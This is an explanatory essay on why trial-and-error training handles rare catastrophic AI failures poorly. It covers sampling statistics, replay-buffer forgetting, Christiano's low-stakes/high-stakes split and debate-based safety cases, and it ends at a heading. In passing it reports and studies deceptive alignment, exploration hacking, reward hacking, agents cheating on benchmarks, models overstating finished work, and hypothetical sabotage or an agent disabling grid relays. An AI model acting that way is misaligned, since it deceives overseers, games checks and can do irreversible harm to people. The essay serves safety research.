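# Aligning advanced AI when catastrophic failures cannot be learned from by trial and error

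## Why rare catastrophic actions escape trial-and-error training

Machine learning builds software through repeated correction instead of explicit instructions. Engineers choose a measure of success, let a program attempt a task many times, and adjust the program after each batch of attempts so that it scores better on the next. Mistakes lower the score, and the adjustments make those mistakes less likely. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend, relies heavily on this method. The method works badly for actions so harmful that even one is unacceptable and so rare that they may never occur during training.

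Researchers draw different conclusions from this problem. Some want to handle catastrophic failures separately from ordinary ones, with different tools. Others think developers will get only one attempt at the dangerous stage of AI development and must succeed without rehearsal. Some look for failures before a system is deployed, and others design systems that hold back and ask for help. More optimistic researchers expect smaller accidents to teach developers enough to prevent large ones. All of these positions start from the same facts about training and the same short probability argument.

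### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that works most literally by trial and error. The learner, called an agent, follows a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in the current situation. For a household robot, the situation is what its cameras show, and the actions are movements of its wheels and arms. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text produced so far, and each action adds another fragment of text. After an attempt of one action or thousands, a reward function gives the result a numerical score. The robot might earn a point for each clean room and lose one for each broken vase. A chatbot's score might come from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer.

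Training then changes the policy. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), a textbook, sets out the basic algorithm, REINFORCE. The agent runs its policy for an episode, the algorithm adds up the reward that followed each action, and it shifts the policy's parameters so that actions with high returns become more probable and actions with low returns less so. Each shift rests on a noisy sample, and only the average over many episodes points reliably towards improvement. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), boils the rule down to making "good sampled actions more likely and bad sampled actions less likely". The important word there is "sampled". Methods of this family, known as policy gradients, need no theory of how the world works, only the results of actions that the agent has actually tried. (Other kinds of training lower a loss, a measure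 of error, instead of raising a reward. The argument that follows applies to them too.)

The training distribution is the set of situations that come up in training, along with how often each one occurs. Deployment is the period after training, when the system does real work, and the situations it meets then may differ. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it meets later, such as when a robot that learned to clean in bungalows goes to work in a house with stairs.

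### Average case and worst case

Ordinary training is average-case training, which improves a system's expected score over the situations it trains on. Worst-case training has the harder aim of producing a system that behaves acceptably in every situation, including ones it has not encountered. A system that does well nearly all the time can have a high average score and still fail the worst-case standard.

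Suppose the household robot now works beside a stairwell. While cleaning ten thousand rooms, it once drives off the top step and lands on someone below. Averaged over all those rooms, the accident barely changes its score, and a robot that works one percent faster but falls once may well outscore a slower robot that never falls. No family would choose between them that way. The same problem could arise with more at stake if an AI agent had administrator access to the control systems of a regional power network. Suppose it handles thousands of maintenance requests without error, then receives a corrupted sensor feed along with an instruction to restore service whatever the consequences. It disables the protective relays and burns out transformers that take many months to replace.

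A catastrophe, in this literature, is a harm that nobody can repair, so even one is unacceptable. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* calls a behaviour catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. Tail risk is the probability of such rare, severe behaviour. Most errors, such as a robot leaving streaks on the floor, occur in low-stakes settings, where no small number of decisions matters much and developers can retrain the system in time to correct errors. In a high-stakes setting, one or a few decisions can do irreparable harm before anyone retrains the system.

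The stairwell and the power network also differ in the source of the danger. A stairwell is an environmental hazard, meaning that the danger is in the surroundings and does not depend on what the agent wants. If the maintenance agent disabled the relays because that advanced its own goal, that would be an agent-chosen failure, a harmful act that results from the agent's own optimisation or aims.

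Training against catastrophes requires a catastrophe detector (sometimes called an oracle), which is a person, model or procedure that judges whether a given action or transcript is catastrophic. The Alignment Research Center assumes one for a hypothetical engineering assistant that must never propose anything like a doomsday device, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build a detector that would catch a reasonable share of catastrophes and still let the assistant be useful. This gap is serious, but even a perfect detector would not fix the shortage of training signal.

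### How little a rare failure moves the average

Suppose a policy fails with probability ε on each action, earns an average reward of R when nothing goes wrong, and loses C, in the same units, when it fails. Its expected score per action is (1 − ε)R − εC, or about R − εC when ε is small, so failures lower the average by only about εC.

Suppose a policy earns a reward R of 1 for ordinary work and has a one-in-a-million chance, ε, of a catastrophic failure with a penalty C of 1,000. The risk of failure lowers its average reward by 0.001, to 0.999. A second policy that does the ordinary work 0.2% better but fails twice as often averages 1.002 minus 0.002, or 1.000. Training that maximizes average reward will therefore move towards the more dangerous policy.

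Raising the penalty C to ten million would let the safer policy win easily if training could use the true average reward, because the same one-in-a-million failure would take 10 points off an average of 1. But training has to estimate the average from samples, and n independent samples all miss a failure of probability ε with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is close to e^(−nε). For ε of one in a million and a million samples, that is 37%. In those runs the estimated penalty from failure is zero, whatever the value of C. Another 37% of runs contain one failure, and the remaining 26% contain two or more.

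When a catastrophic action does appear in the samples, a huge penalty can distort training. One instance in a million samples, with a penalty of ten million, shifts the estimated average by 10 points, ten times the ordinary reward. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) describes a milder version of this as a defect of standard methods, because a rare action with a bad outcome can disproportionately distort the direction of an update. A designer who raises C therefore gets no information from most batches and, very rarely, an update that disrupts everything else the policy has learned.

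Deployment involves many more actions than training, so the failure does show up there. Over a billion actions, the policy that had a 37% chance of getting through training without a failure fails about 1,000 times. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that language models may answer billions of queries, so a one-in-a-million failure is already a large risk.

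### What training does to an action it never samples

The difficulty depends both on the probability that a training run misses the failure and on what happens to a bad action during updates in which it does not appear.

A policy network gives each available action a score, its logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) derives the intended change in each logit from a single update. The sampled action's logit changes by η(1 − P)A, where η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, P is the action's probability, and A is the advantage, meaning how much better the action turned out than the policy's average. Every other action's logit changes by −ηQA, where Q is that action's probability.

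Suppose a catastrophic action has a probability of one in a million. If the policy samples it, its logit falls by almost the full step. If the policy samples another action, the catastrophic action's logit moves by a millionth of a step. It falls if the other action did well. If the other action did badly, it rises, because the probability that the punished action loses is redistributed among the other actions.

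Averaged over everything the policy might sample, these cases give an expected change of ηεA. The pressure on a bad action is therefore proportional to the action's probability. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) also includes this probability in its analysis. If training applies only this direct pressure, each halving of a bad action's probability takes more updates than the last. For example, halving the probability of a one-in-a-million action takes about a thousand times as many updates as halving the probability of a one-in-a-thousand action.

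Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) reach a compatible result in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They show that the change in how often a model displays a trait equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which an update multiplies each output's probability. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a yes-or-no trait of frequency ε, the covariance equals ε times the average proportional change among the outputs that display the trait. An update can therefore change a rare trait's frequency only by a tiny absolute amount, and cannot change it at all if no output displays the trait.

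That last statement is strictly true of a policy that is a table with a separate entry for every situation, but neural networks share parameters between situations, so an update in one changes behaviour in others. Zhao and colleagues point out that an output loses probability directly only if the model samples it. Otherwise it loses probability indirectly, when other outputs gain probability or when an update against something similar generalises. Any hope that ordinary training will deal with unseen catastrophes depends mostly on this generalisation. That hope is often reasonable, since a model that has learned to refuse a hundred kinds of dangerous request will probably refuse a new kind.

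But generalisation can also be strong and wrong. Zabounidis and colleagues show this with a corridor that ends in a staircase. The action "descend" achieves nothing in the corridor, so every update there makes it less likely. Because the network represents the corridor and the staircase in similar ways, the probability of descending at the staircase falls exponentially before the agent ever reaches it. They prove this for policies whose logits are linear in shared features, and they find the necessary overlap in deep networks too, with correlations of 0.4 to 0.8 between the relevant internal representations. They worry about training suppressing a useful action too early, but the same mechanism can make a harmful action more likely. Driving forward worked well for the household robot in every bungalow, and because parameters are shared, training also made it more likely to drive forward at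 the top of the stairs.

An experiment by Soubki and colleagues shows that a model can learn something the reward was not meant to teach. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers, and added to each question a suggestion from a supposed other person. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. The reward was not based on deference, but following the suggestions earned reward on average.

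The most direct evidence that average reward can hide rare bad outputs comes from a toy experiment by Zhao and colleagues. They trained DistilGPT2, a very small language model, on a single prompt, with reward from a toxicity classifier. They limited its answers to two tokens (fragments of text) so that they could calculate the exact probability of an offensive answer at every stage. Two standard reinforcement learning methods cut that probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. A variant that used a second model to find bad outputs to train against kept reducing it to a far lower level. All the methods earned nearly identical average reward, so a developer who watched only the reward curve could not have told the policies apart. The experiment is tiny, and the variant may work less well as failures get rarer because, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, a model that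 starts out with very few bad outputs may give the second model little to learn from.

### What a clean test record supports

Developers can also test the finished system. If testers run n independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the rate p at which a run with no failures would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which makes p about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

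Testing can detect common failures with relatively few trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses this point to argue against blanket scepticism about benchmarks. If the harm rate is 1%, a test of 299 prompts has less than a 5% chance of finding no harm, and the AdvBench test set has 520 prompts. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates reinforcement learning policies, needs only about 45 episodes without a failure to support a failure rate under 5% at 90% confidence. In both cases, the required number of trials grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the failure rate being tested for.

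Because of that proportionality, ruling out rare failures takes a huge number of trials. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a billion takes three billion trials without a failure. A robot that needs ten seconds per trial would finish in about 950 years. A language model would finish much faster, but somebody would have to supply three billion inputs that resemble what users will send, and a reliable detector would have to judge every output. Measuring the failure rate takes even more trials than showing that it is below some limit. *SCARCE* (2026) gives the usual requirement for plain sampling as 100 divided by the failure probability, which here means a hundred billion trials. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, call naive sampling infeasible for probabilities between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion. Researchers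 have devised methods that estimate such probabilities without waiting for a failure, but how far to trust them is disputed.

The table sets a test of a million trials against a deployment of a billion actions.

| Failure probability | Chance that the test sees nothing | Expected failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 100 |
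| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 10 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% | 1 |

Suppose a failure has probability ε per action, developers test m samples, and the deployed system takes N actions. Testing will probably miss the failure if ε is well below 1/m, and people should expect to see it in deployment if ε is about 1/N or higher. In an example from *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), one prompt in a hundred million leads a chat model to comply with a request it should refuse, developers test a million prompts, and users send ten billion. The expected number of failures in testing is 0.01, so developers will almost certainly see none, but about a hundred will occur in deployment.

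For a catastrophe, even one expected occurrence over the deployment (Nε = 1) is far too many. Suppose a developer wants at most a 1% chance of any failure over the whole deployment. Then ε must be no more than 0.01/N, and by the rule of three, the developer needs 300N failure-free trials to support that bound, a test 300 times the size of the deployment. Testing more carefully doesn't reduce this number as long as failure-free trials are the only evidence.

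All of these figures also assume that the test resembles deployment, and distribution shift can break that assumption. Say a system fails once in a thousand times on some odd type of input, and that type makes up one in a million test inputs. The overall failure rate is one in a billion. If the product then reaches new users for whom the odd type is one input in a hundred, the rate rises ten thousand times, to one in a hundred thousand, though the system has not changed. Attackers who search for inputs that trigger failures produce the same effect faster. The Alignment Research Center adds a more troubling source of mismatch, a capable system that avoids catastrophic acts when it suspects it is in training. A system is called deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training because doing so serves other aims. For such a system, the failure rate in testing is a poor guide to the rate in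 use, however many trials the testers run.

### How success removes failures from the data

So far ε has been a fixed number, but in practice it changes during training. The better training works, the fewer failures are left to learn from. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes how this can lead an agent to repeat disasters it had learned to avoid. The paper studied deep Q-networks, the dominant method at the time. In these, a neural network estimates the total future reward of each action, and the agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. The network learns from a replay buffer, a fixed-size store of recent experience. As the agent gets better at avoiding disaster, uneventful experience displaces the old disasters from the buffer. Nothing in the data then keeps the estimates for dangerous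 situations from drifting, and the agent can return to its old behavior and have the accident again. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car that had to hit a few pedestrians now and then to remember not to. Large penalties do not help, because they leave the buffer along with the episodes that carried them.

Adventure Seeker is a simple game built to show how a network can learn to avoid a catastrophe and then lose that ability. A player stands on a hill and can step left or right, with a little random noise in each step. Reward is proportional to height, and the player dies by going over the edge at the top. The best strategy is to climb and turn back before the edge. The network found a good policy early on and avoided the fall, but with further training it collapsed to a policy that always moves uphill, over the edge. On Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on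 a moving cart, a perfect policy never drops the pole, yet the network settled into a constant rate of failures.

Their remedy was a second network, a "fear model", that predicts whether catastrophe is within a few steps and subtracts a penalty if it is. It is an early relative of the safety critic, a learned model that estimates how likely an action is to lead to an unsafe state, which designers then use to block or penalise the action. The fear model kept its own permanent store of dangerous states, so later successes could not displace them. On Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. Replaying the old catastrophes more often, without treating the states around them as dangerous, did no better than the unmodified network. Results on Atari games were more mixed. In Seaquest, the fear model raised the score but barely changed the rate of lost lives. A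 theorem in the same paper shows that if the best policy visits the danger zone with probability at most ε, a penalty of size λ lowers average reward by at most λε, so the loss is small when good behaviour seldom goes near the danger.

The effect also occurs in agents newer than deep Q-networks. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents that learned four parking manoeuvres in sequence, for 500,000 steps each. ("Catastrophic forgetting" means a network's abrupt loss of old skills, whether or not it causes harm.) One agent, with a buffer of a million steps, retained the first manoeuvre while examples of it remained in the buffer and lost it as newer data replaced them. This supports the buffer explanation, but the experimenters switched the tasks, so it doesn't show an agent whose own success caused the loss. Ju, Peters and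 Arenz (2026) describe a case closer to the original in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, which uses simulated four-legged robots. They warn that as the policy improves and the robots fall less often, the network that predicts falls can overfit to recent safe data and lose the failure modes it had learned. They keep unsafe samples in a separate buffer and draw a fixed share of every training batch from it, which is essentially the 2016 solution.

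The effect also occurs when the missing data never existed. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) examines safety critics trained on the experience of a policy built to be safe. The buffer then holds only safe actions, so the critic gets almost no training on the riskier, task-oriented actions it will have to evaluate in use. *SGPC* (2026), on reinforcement learning under safety constraints, describes a relapse with a different cause. A common method raises the penalty for unsafe behaviour while violations continue and lowers it when the policy becomes safe. Once the penalty is low, reward dominates again, and the policy can return to unsafe behaviour and repeat the cycle.

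Zhao and colleagues observe that as a language model improves under training on human feedback, it samples undesirable outputs less often, so those outputs receive fewer direct corrections. In their experiments improvement slowed, but they report no relapse.

### Rarely seen, and never safe to see

Catastrophic failures are hard to learn from by trial and error because they rarely occur during training or testing, and nobody can let one happen in order to observe it.

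The second difficulty is the lack of examples to learn from, which is easy to overlook because many remedies assume that examples exist. The fear model needed only a few deaths to learn from, and a few deaths in a video game do no harm. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) object to using such methods on robots, because an agent that must visit dangerous states to learn about them may wreck the machine. They add that death often provides no feedback, since the episode ends without a penalty. Their own agent learns from a short sequence of images that shows a danger, much as a child learns from a parent's warning. This works when somebody already knows what the danger looks like, but nobody has a recording of a highly capable AI system causing irreparable harm in a way that no one had thought of.

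Failures that are both rare and irreparable are difficult to train against, because the usual remedy for scarce data is to collect more, and here that would mean letting the catastrophe happen. When failures are rare but not irreparable, researchers can use adversarial training, which repeatedly searches for situations in which a system fails and trains it on them. If nobody can construct the failing input, one proposal is relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary only needs to find a pseudo-input, a description of a situation or class of situations that stands in for the actual input. When the harm is irreparable but common enough to have happened before, records and simulations can supply examples, or a cautious learner can ask a supervisor, called a mentor, for a safe action.

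## The view that low-stakes and high-stakes failures are separate problems

In 2021 Paul Christiano, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, proposed dividing alignment into two problems according to how much harm a mistake can do. The low-stakes problem covers decisions where developers can tolerate mistakes and correct them by retraining, while the high-stakes problem covers catastrophes. Christiano, who also explained the split in an interview with podcast host Daniel Filan, argued that ordinary trial and error should handle low-stakes failures as long as the training signal is good. Researchers can then work on the training signal without having to solve rare disasters at the same time.

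Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". Only average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain. The condition applies to all the AI systems in the world together, and they must be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or seize control of resources. If a system tries, developers must have time to retrain it before anything irreversible happens. Christiano does not expect the assumption to hold in practice, but he uses it to define an easier problem whose solution he hopes will help with the full one.

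Under this assumption, rare failures are much less of a problem. A failure that escaped testing does little harm when it occurs, and developers add it to the training data. Distribution shift also does little harm, because any drop in performance lasts only until developers retrain the system on the new inputs. Developers don't have to anticipate tricky situations, because they can train on the ones that arise, but they do need a reward that ranks decisions correctly in those situations.

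### The bound and the argument for it

In the formal version, an AI system receives a sequence of inputs x[1], x[2], …, x[T] and produces outputs y[1], y[2], …, y[T]. U[t](y) is the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and then acts as an aligned system would at every later step. Because later behaviour is assumed to be aligned, U[t] isolates the effect of a single decision. ρ is an upper limit on the difference between U[t](y) and U[t](y′) for any two outputs, so it limits how much one decision can matter. The delay k is the number of decisions it takes for new data to reach the model, so the system that acts at step t + k has trained on everything up to step t.

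The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system would have achieved, meaning that the shortfall, which learning theorists call regret, grows no faster than some constant times ρk√T. Total regret can keep rising, but √T grows more slowly than T, so the regret per decision shrinks towards zero.

The argument starts by supposing that developers can compute U exactly and that the delay is one step. (Christiano considers longer delays essentially the same.) Write y\*[t] for the output an aligned system would choose at step t. Then U[1](y\*[1]) is the value of aligned decisions all the way through, U[T](y[T]) is the value the real system achieves, and the regret is the gap between them. Because U[t](y[t]) already assumes aligned behaviour from step t + 1 onwards, it equals U[t+1](y\*[t+1]). Each step starts from the value at which the previous one ended, and so the gap breaks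 up into per-step differences:

U[1](y\*[1]) − U[T](y[T]) = the sum over all t of (U[t](y\*[t]) − U[t](y[t]))

Suppose aligned decisions throughout would be worth 100. The real system's first output is a mistake that lowers the achievable total to 99.5, its second is as good as the aligned one, and its third lowers the total to 99.3. The regret is 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7.

Developers can therefore reduce the total by training on single decisions, rewarding each output with an estimate of its U[t]. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent, which moves the model's parameters a small step in the direction that would have improved the latest samples. For convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, a standard proof shows that the regret on a stream of inputs is at most D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2, where D is the distance from the starting parameters to the best fixed ones, G is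 the steepest slope the loss can have, and η is the step size. The first term is the regret from moving slowly towards good parameters, and the second is the regret from overreacting to each sample. Setting η to D/(G√T) makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of DG√T. G scales with ρ, because larger differences in utility make steeper slopes. The proof doesn't assume that later inputs resemble earlier ones, which is why distribution shift adds so little regret.

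The losses of neural networks are not convex, so the proof does not cover them, and gradient descent could settle on poor parameters. Christiano acknowledges this but argues heuristically that if gradient descent misses the optimum, it does so for aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He adds that any satisfactory alignment method already has to explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. This moves much of the burden onto the alignment method. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) likewise complained in its 2025 research agenda that convergence results in learning theory hold only if everything is convex. The team hopes that theories closer to real neural networks will do better.

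Two other problems remain. The textbook result compares the learner with one fixed set of parameters, while Christiano's aligned comparison model changes over time. Also, no one can compute U exactly when the effects of a decision take years to show. He thinks weaker forms of the claim hold despite both problems, and said he would change his mind if experiments went against it.

### What the bound permits

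In the table below, each decision is worth 1, so the total value at stake equals the number of decisions. The figures ignore constants.

| Most that one decision can cost (ρ) | Retraining delay (k) | Decisions (T) | Permitted loss (ρk√T) | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 million | 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 million | 1 million | 1% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 million | 100% |
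| 10 | 100 | 1 million | 1 million | 100% |
| 1 million | 100 | 1 million | 100 billion | 100,000 times the total |

Running the system for a hundred times as many decisions cuts the permitted loss from 10% of the total to 1%. Retraining ten times less often raises it from 10% to 100%. The fourth row is perhaps the most surprising, because a single decision there can lose only 10, a hundred-thousandth of the total value, and the bound is already useless. The bound is an upper limit on the loss, so a real system might do far better, but developers would need some other reason to expect that.

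In the last row, a single decision can destroy everything, so ρ equals the total value. Faster retraining doesn't help, since the permitted loss is still the total value even with a delay of one step and only one decision. Trial and error fails here because nothing is left to improve after the error. For such cases, some learning theorists replace the sum of losses with the probability of never suffering a catastrophe, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) has the learner consult a mentor.

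Regret also measures distance from the best outcome, not harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that theoretical results of this general kind cannot distinguish suboptimal outcomes from catastrophic ones. They propose two other reference points. Baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. Orthogonal value is what they would get from a course of events unrelated to their preferences, and is typically far lower. The degree of catastrophe depends on how far performance falls from baseline value towards orthogonal value.

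Suppose an aligned system would achieve 100, having no system would give 95, and the orthogonal value is 10. A regret of 10 leaves people with 90, which is worse than having no system, although the loss is only about 6% of the way from 95 to the orthogonal value. If having no system would give 60, the same regret would leave them much better off with the system. A regret bound of 10% is therefore hard to interpret until someone estimates what would have happened without the AI.

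### Stakes as a fact about the environment

Researchers often divide alignment into outer alignment, finding an objective that captures what people want, and inner alignment, building a system that robustly pursues that objective. The low-stakes problem corresponds roughly to outer alignment. Christiano thought "outer alignment" was too vague to work on directly, partly because it doesn't specify how good the objective has to be. In a low-stakes setting, the objective only has to reward the right behaviour on inputs that actually arise, since developers can retrain on anything new.

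He told Filan that he prefers to divide the problem by stakes because the low-stakes assumption, that nothing can go badly wrong very fast, concerns the environment and not the algorithm. A researcher who instead assumes that a system will internalise its objective has assumed something about the thing they are trying to build, and is liable to end up with methods that rely mostly on that assumption. The low-stakes assumption makes this less likely, because the rest of the problem still needs solving.

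The remaining half covers high-stakes failures, such as Christiano's example of a system that behaves well on its training distribution except that, once in every quadrillion decisions, it decides to start killing people. Such a system could satisfy an average-case guarantee. He groups this failure with distribution shift because in both cases the system meets something missing from its finite training data. To make the high-stakes half workable on its own, he assumes a catastrophe detector and asks for a system that never causes a catastrophe, even in unfamiliar conditions. He began with the low-stakes half partly because he could define it but did not yet know how to formulate the problem of catastrophes.

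Daniel Ziegler, who led adversarial training at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, credited the division to Christiano's *Low-stakes Alignment* in a 2022 conversation with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. He called the two parts scalable oversight, which means giving accurate feedback on work that humans struggle to judge, and catastrophe minimisation, for which his team was trying adversarial training. He explained that solving the first would not solve the second, because a perfect training signal might take many model runs or a group of human experts to produce. Developers could not apply it to every action in deployment, so the system would have to be right without it. A system could also do whatever scored perfectly in training and then fail afterwards.

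Ziegler did not think the two parts were fully separate. If overseers can't tell good work from bad, he said, training may produce a deceptively aligned system that gets past whatever oversight exists. So a weakness in the low-stakes half can cause a high-stakes failure. Christiano also doubts that a finished solution will have one set of techniques for each half. He defends the division as a way to choose research problems, and it is easier to justify for that purpose than as a plan for a safe system.

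### Slow ruin and rising stakes

A low-stakes world can still end badly. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in small steps over thousands of days. If people cannot understand what AI systems are doing, things can get worse over a thousand steps, none of which anyone could recognise as a mistake. In the interview, he compared humanity in that world to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, finds that nothing ever really happens, and can't work out whom to hold accountable.

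The regret bound does not rule out this outcome, because the proof assumes a correct objective. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives a version for objectives that are only mostly right, O(ρk√T + ρε′T), where ε′ is the fraction of cases in which the trained system is still wrong. The added term grows in proportion to T. With ρ = 1 and ε′ = 1%, it amounts to a loss of 1% of the total value, however long the system runs. If the objective is wrong about every decision, ε′ is 1 and the bound permits the loss of all the value, though no single decision loses more than 1. Christiano accepts this objection, because he counts supplying an objective that registers such harm as part of the low-stakes problem.

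A stronger objection is that stakes change, because they depend on how much access a system has and how fast it acts, and developers change both. If the system in the first row of the table works a hundred times faster over the same calendar time, with the retraining schedule unchanged, it makes 10,000 decisions between updates and 100 million in all, and the permitted loss rises from 10% of the total to 100%. Running a hundred copies in parallel has the same effect. More access increases the loss through ρ. The power-network agent could burn out transformers only because it had administrator access.

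A low-stakes deployment can become high-stakes when the AI is upgraded, even if its job and access stay the same. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Joe Carlsmith separates safe inputs from dangerous ones, which are situations that give an AI a real chance of successful rogue behaviour. He argues that safe inputs become scarcer as AI systems grow more capable, unless developers restrict the systems' options to match. A superintelligence that is good enough at manipulation might be dangerous to talk to at any length, and one that is good enough at hacking might be dangerous to run on most available computers.

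Christiano answers that the low-stakes assumption describes a real problem that somebody faces, and a training method that raises the stakes cannot rely on it. That is a fair rule for judging research proposals, but developers still have to find out whether their own situation is low-stakes or high-stakes.

### Keeping the stakes low on purpose

Buhl and colleagues treat low stakes as something to engineer. They sketch a safety case for an AI that does research inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is safe in a particular use. The AI would handle tasks that might take a person 5 to 15 days. One copy answers developers' questions but cannot run code, and the company logs and monitors its conversations. A second copy works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which developers reset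 the datacentre.

The training signal comes from debate, in which two AI systems argue over whether an answer is right and a human, or a model of a human, judges. The reward depends on the verdict. Debate continues during deployment for every answer and action, with retraining every k steps. A separately trained checker also debates the finished paper several times, and developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

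Training is supposed to keep the share of bad actions below some rate ε. To argue that a system is safe, Buhl and colleagues treat each remaining error as though a fully hostile system had chosen it, and try to show that sabotage would need more bad actions in one run than the error rate allows. With invented numbers, a run of 10,000 actions at an error rate of 0.1% would contain about 10 bad actions. The design looks safe if sabotage takes 100 bad actions, but the argument fails if it takes only one.

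That assumption of hostility matters because standard learning theory treats errors as randomly distributed. UK AISI warns that in the worst case, an advanced system controls where its failures occur. The sketch also depends on the system trying its best in training. A model might avoid certain successful strategies so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule this out, and they do not consider the argument strong with current techniques.

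Buhl and colleagues accept that their sketch fails in two places for high-stakes uses. A few errors are enough to cause disaster, and developers can no longer rely on retraining to correct a system that changes its behaviour after release. They hope the sketch can be extended, either by applying the debate process to many candidate actions before any of them takes effect or by finding ways to search for contexts in which a model would behave badly. UK AISI's list of what alignment methods must achieve also has separate entries for rewarding behaviour that humans cannot efficiently judge and for worst-case guarantees that go beyond the error bounds from training. Buhl and colleagues still see a use for solving the low-stakes problem alone, because early advanced systems could, under careful conditions, do research that helps to make later and more dangerous systems safe.

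### How much of the low-stakes half remains

Some people who follow the debate now think the low-stakes problem is nearly solved, and with it most of outer alignment. The strongest recent evidence for this view comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In that study, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known failures in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and scoring them on several benchmarks.

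Trial and error worked here as Christiano hoped. In all ten cases the top method beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents' best methods also outscored the best ideas from experienced human researchers on all seven failures for which the humans had proposed ideas, although the humans could not revise theirs after seeing results.

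The approach worked on failures that Chen and colleagues chose because they could already be scored. They contrast these with failures in scalable oversight, where flawed human judgement may let errors pass. Even with clear benchmarks, 2.4% of the 1,601 agent runs they monitored involved cheating, such as secretly using benchmark data. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* similarly argues that developers can fix a problem and try again as long as a human can read a transcript and tell whether something is wrong. They lose the ability to check when a system is smarter than its overseers. Christiano's definition of low stakes includes those cases, since a decision can have minor consequences and still be too complicated for any human to judge.

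Current models already have some problems here. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes models that oversell their work, downplay problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. This is one researcher's experience, not a measurement. Still, an AI company employee who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" responded in the comments without disputing any of the post's specific claims.

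Debate might supply a better signal, and experiments are somewhat encouraging. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate reduced reward hacking, or earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, when a weak AI judge oversaw a stronger model. The paper warns that results may differ on tasks that involve value judgements or outputs that humans find hard to evaluate. It also reports that when the proposed solution is wrong, convincing a judge of the right answer seems considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared oversight in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but success fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

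## The view that only one attempt counts

Christiano's division lets researchers set catastrophes aside while they work on ordinary mistakes. Some more pessimistic researchers think the outcome depends entirely on avoiding catastrophes. They argue that developers may correct thousands of mistakes in weaker systems, but the first AI able to wipe out humanity has to be safe the first time anyone runs it, because if it isn't, nobody will be left to correct it.

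The idea predates modern machine learning. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or drastically and permanently reduce its potential. He argued that people learned to cope with epidemics, wars and industrial accidents by living through many of them. The approach to existential risks, he wrote, "cannot be one of trial-and-error", because nobody gets to see what happens, limit the damage and do better next time. Societies have to foresee new threats and pay for prevention before any disaster has shown the need for it. His list of threats included a badly programmed superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating machine to do so, killing the person who asked.

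Bostrom's point applies equally to asteroids. It establishes that failure would be final, but not that failure is likely. Showing that AI is especially dangerous requires a further argument that what developers learn from weaker systems will not prepare them for the dangerous one.

### The first critical try

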